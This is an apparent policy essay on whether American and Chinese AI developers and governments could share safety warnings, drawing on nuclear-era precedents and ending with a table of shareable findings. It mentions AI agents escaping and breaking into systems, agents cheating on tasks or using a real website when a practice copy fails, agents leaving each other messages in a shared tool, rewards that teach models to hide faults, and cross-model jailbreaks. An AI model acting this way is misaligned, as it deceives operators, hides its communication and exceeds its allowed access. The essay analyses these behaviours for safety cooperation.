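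The nearest case in AI is the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model that *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek added information about the model's safety in response to comments from outside reviewers, including one at Hugging Face. The paper reports R1's results on several public safety tests, some of them developed by American researchers. The review changed what DeepSeek disclosed, and Western tests evidently reached a Chinese developer, but the case does not show that anyone fixed the model because of a foreign warning.

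There seems to be no public record of an American or Chinese developer fixing a model because a company in the other country had reported a fault in its own. Such repairs could easily go unrecorded, since a Chinese engineer who read OpenAI's July statement and checked her own test machines would have had no reason to announce the check.

### Why either side might send a warning

An AI agent that escapes in one country can do damage in the other within minutes. In July, Hugging Face could not at first tell whose AI system had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital and the agents had come from an American company, Chinese officials might well have suspected the US government. Promptly telling China whose agents they were and how to shut them out would have protected the hospital and reduced the risk of retaliation. The US government would benefit from giving such a warning even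 if it did not care about Chinese patients.

Many useful warnings also give away no competitive advantage. Anthropic's account of the visa applications could help Moonshot avoid the same mistake on a government website, possibly an American one.

### Why they might stay silent

The main objection is that safety work often improves the product. Customers want a coding agent that doesn't cheat or stray from its task, so an American company that explained how to prevent this would help a Chinese competitor sell a better agent. Models of technology races suggest that a warning about a new ability could also make a close rival hurry. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel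 that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

American law discourages private warnings more than public ones. Export rules generally don't cover publicly available information, but sending controlled technology privately to a Chinese company can require a licence. A company may share its own secrets, but an engineer who alerted a friend in Beijing without permission would be taking a serious risk. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

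Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws in those products to its industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The Alibaba engineer who found the Log4j flaw could therefore tell Apache, which maintains the software, but could not have told Microsoft. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw, but an American developer should assume that a private warning to a Chinese company may reach the Chinese state.

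Accusations of copying have further reduced trust. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By April, the Frontier Model Forum's members had begun pooling evidence about such copying, so in their best-known joint work they treat Chinese developers as the threat.

Chinese developers have reasons for distrust too. Bessent has said that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese company that admitted its agents had escaped would supply evidence for a ban. The United States also tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage,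 Global Times reports. He is probably right, and although that aim doesn't rule out warnings, it makes them harder to ask for.

These objections are strong for anything that reveals how a company builds its models, but much weaker for reports of faulty test environments, which American companies have already described in public.

### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Rivals have exchanged safety information before. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that lowering the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers informed other plants, but nobody corrected the rods or made sure that Chernobyl's operators understood the danger before a similar reactor there exploded in April 1986.

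Western operators had little influence over Soviet plants, but another accident at one could harm them too. Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's main electricity producer, campaigned for a worldwide version of INPO. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in May 1989. Members report events to one another and send teams to inspect each other's plants. The association set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, so Soviet operators did not have to send their reports to an American office. Both American and Chinese operators belong to it today.

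Much of this favours an AI equivalent run by companies instead of diplomats. But the association began only after a catastrophe, when the Soviet government was already opening up. Soviet and American nuclear plants did not compete with each other, and neither country expected civilian reactors to decide the military balance. The association also can't close a plant, and the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had been a member for two decades when three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011.

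### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

The second precedent is closer to AI because the technology was military. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so some officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, explained the idea in a public speech but kept the design secret, partly hoping that the Soviets would copy the American approach.

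Later proposals to share the locks themselves mostly failed. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but, according to a 2007 *New York Times* report, decided that it could not legally hand over the locks. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material in the 1990s, until a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs and the programme ended.

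Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who compared such cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), argues that a rival can copy a simple safeguard from a description, but sharing a complex one requires engineers to work together and reveal more than they would like. Many AI warnings are simple enough to share by description. The precedent is less helpful for training methods, because a better way to control an AI agent may also make the agent more useful, whereas a lock did not make a Soviet missile more powerful.

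### Which findings could cross the border

The table applies these lessons to findings like those in the 2026 incidents.

| Finding | Would it be safe to send? | What the message could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines have an open internet connection | Yes | The fault and how to check for it |
| Agents use a real website when a practice copy fails | Yes | What the agents did and a test for it |
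| Agents leave one another messages in a shared tool | Yes | The traces to search for |
| A reward teaches a model to hide faults | Only without the method | The symptom and a test, but not the reward |
| A jailbreak works on several companies' models | Only without the method | The kind of request it unlocks, but not the prompt |
| A model can break into well-protected systems | Only without the method | Precautions for defenders, but not how testers drew the ability out |
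| A model gives useful instructions for making a weapon | Neither side would send it | Nothing about the instructions |
| An unrepaired flaw would let outsiders steal a model | Neither side would send it | Nothing until the owner has repaired it |
| A military model fails a classified test | Neither side would send it | Nothing |

A developer can publish the first three, and I think it usually should, because publication avoids the export rules and reaches every Chinese company at once. The next three are harder to divide. A good test for hidden faults can also help a competitor train its model, by rewarding the model for passing. Giving that help is worthwhile if the fault makes agents deceive their operators, but perhaps not if it only makes them slow.

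The channel between the governments would be most useful when time is short and the facts are not yet ready to publish, such as when one country's agents are inside the other's computers.

### A first exchange that would mean something

Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices could show that both governments were serious. But the two delegations could also just repeat what they had already said publicly. A better trial would start with an unannounced message to see whether anyone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had lines of communication for such crises.

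The two sides could then each send one finding from the first group, with a test attached. For example, the US government could describe how agents had used a shared tool to leave messages, and the Chinese government could describe a failure in a Chinese developer's test environment. Each government would pass the finding it received to its leading developers and report back within 30 days how many had run the test and how many had found the problem, without having to name them. If even one company on each side found and fixed a fault this way, it would be the first publicly recorded case.

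Americans could check for themselves whether a Chinese open-weight model had been fixed, but China could not check a closed American model in the same way. The US government would have to offer something in return, perhaps a test by an evaluator that both sides accept.

A real incident would be a harder test of the channel. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, a close American ally, of one breach. The channel would be working if Washington told Beijing within a day or two, before any journalist called, that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese system.
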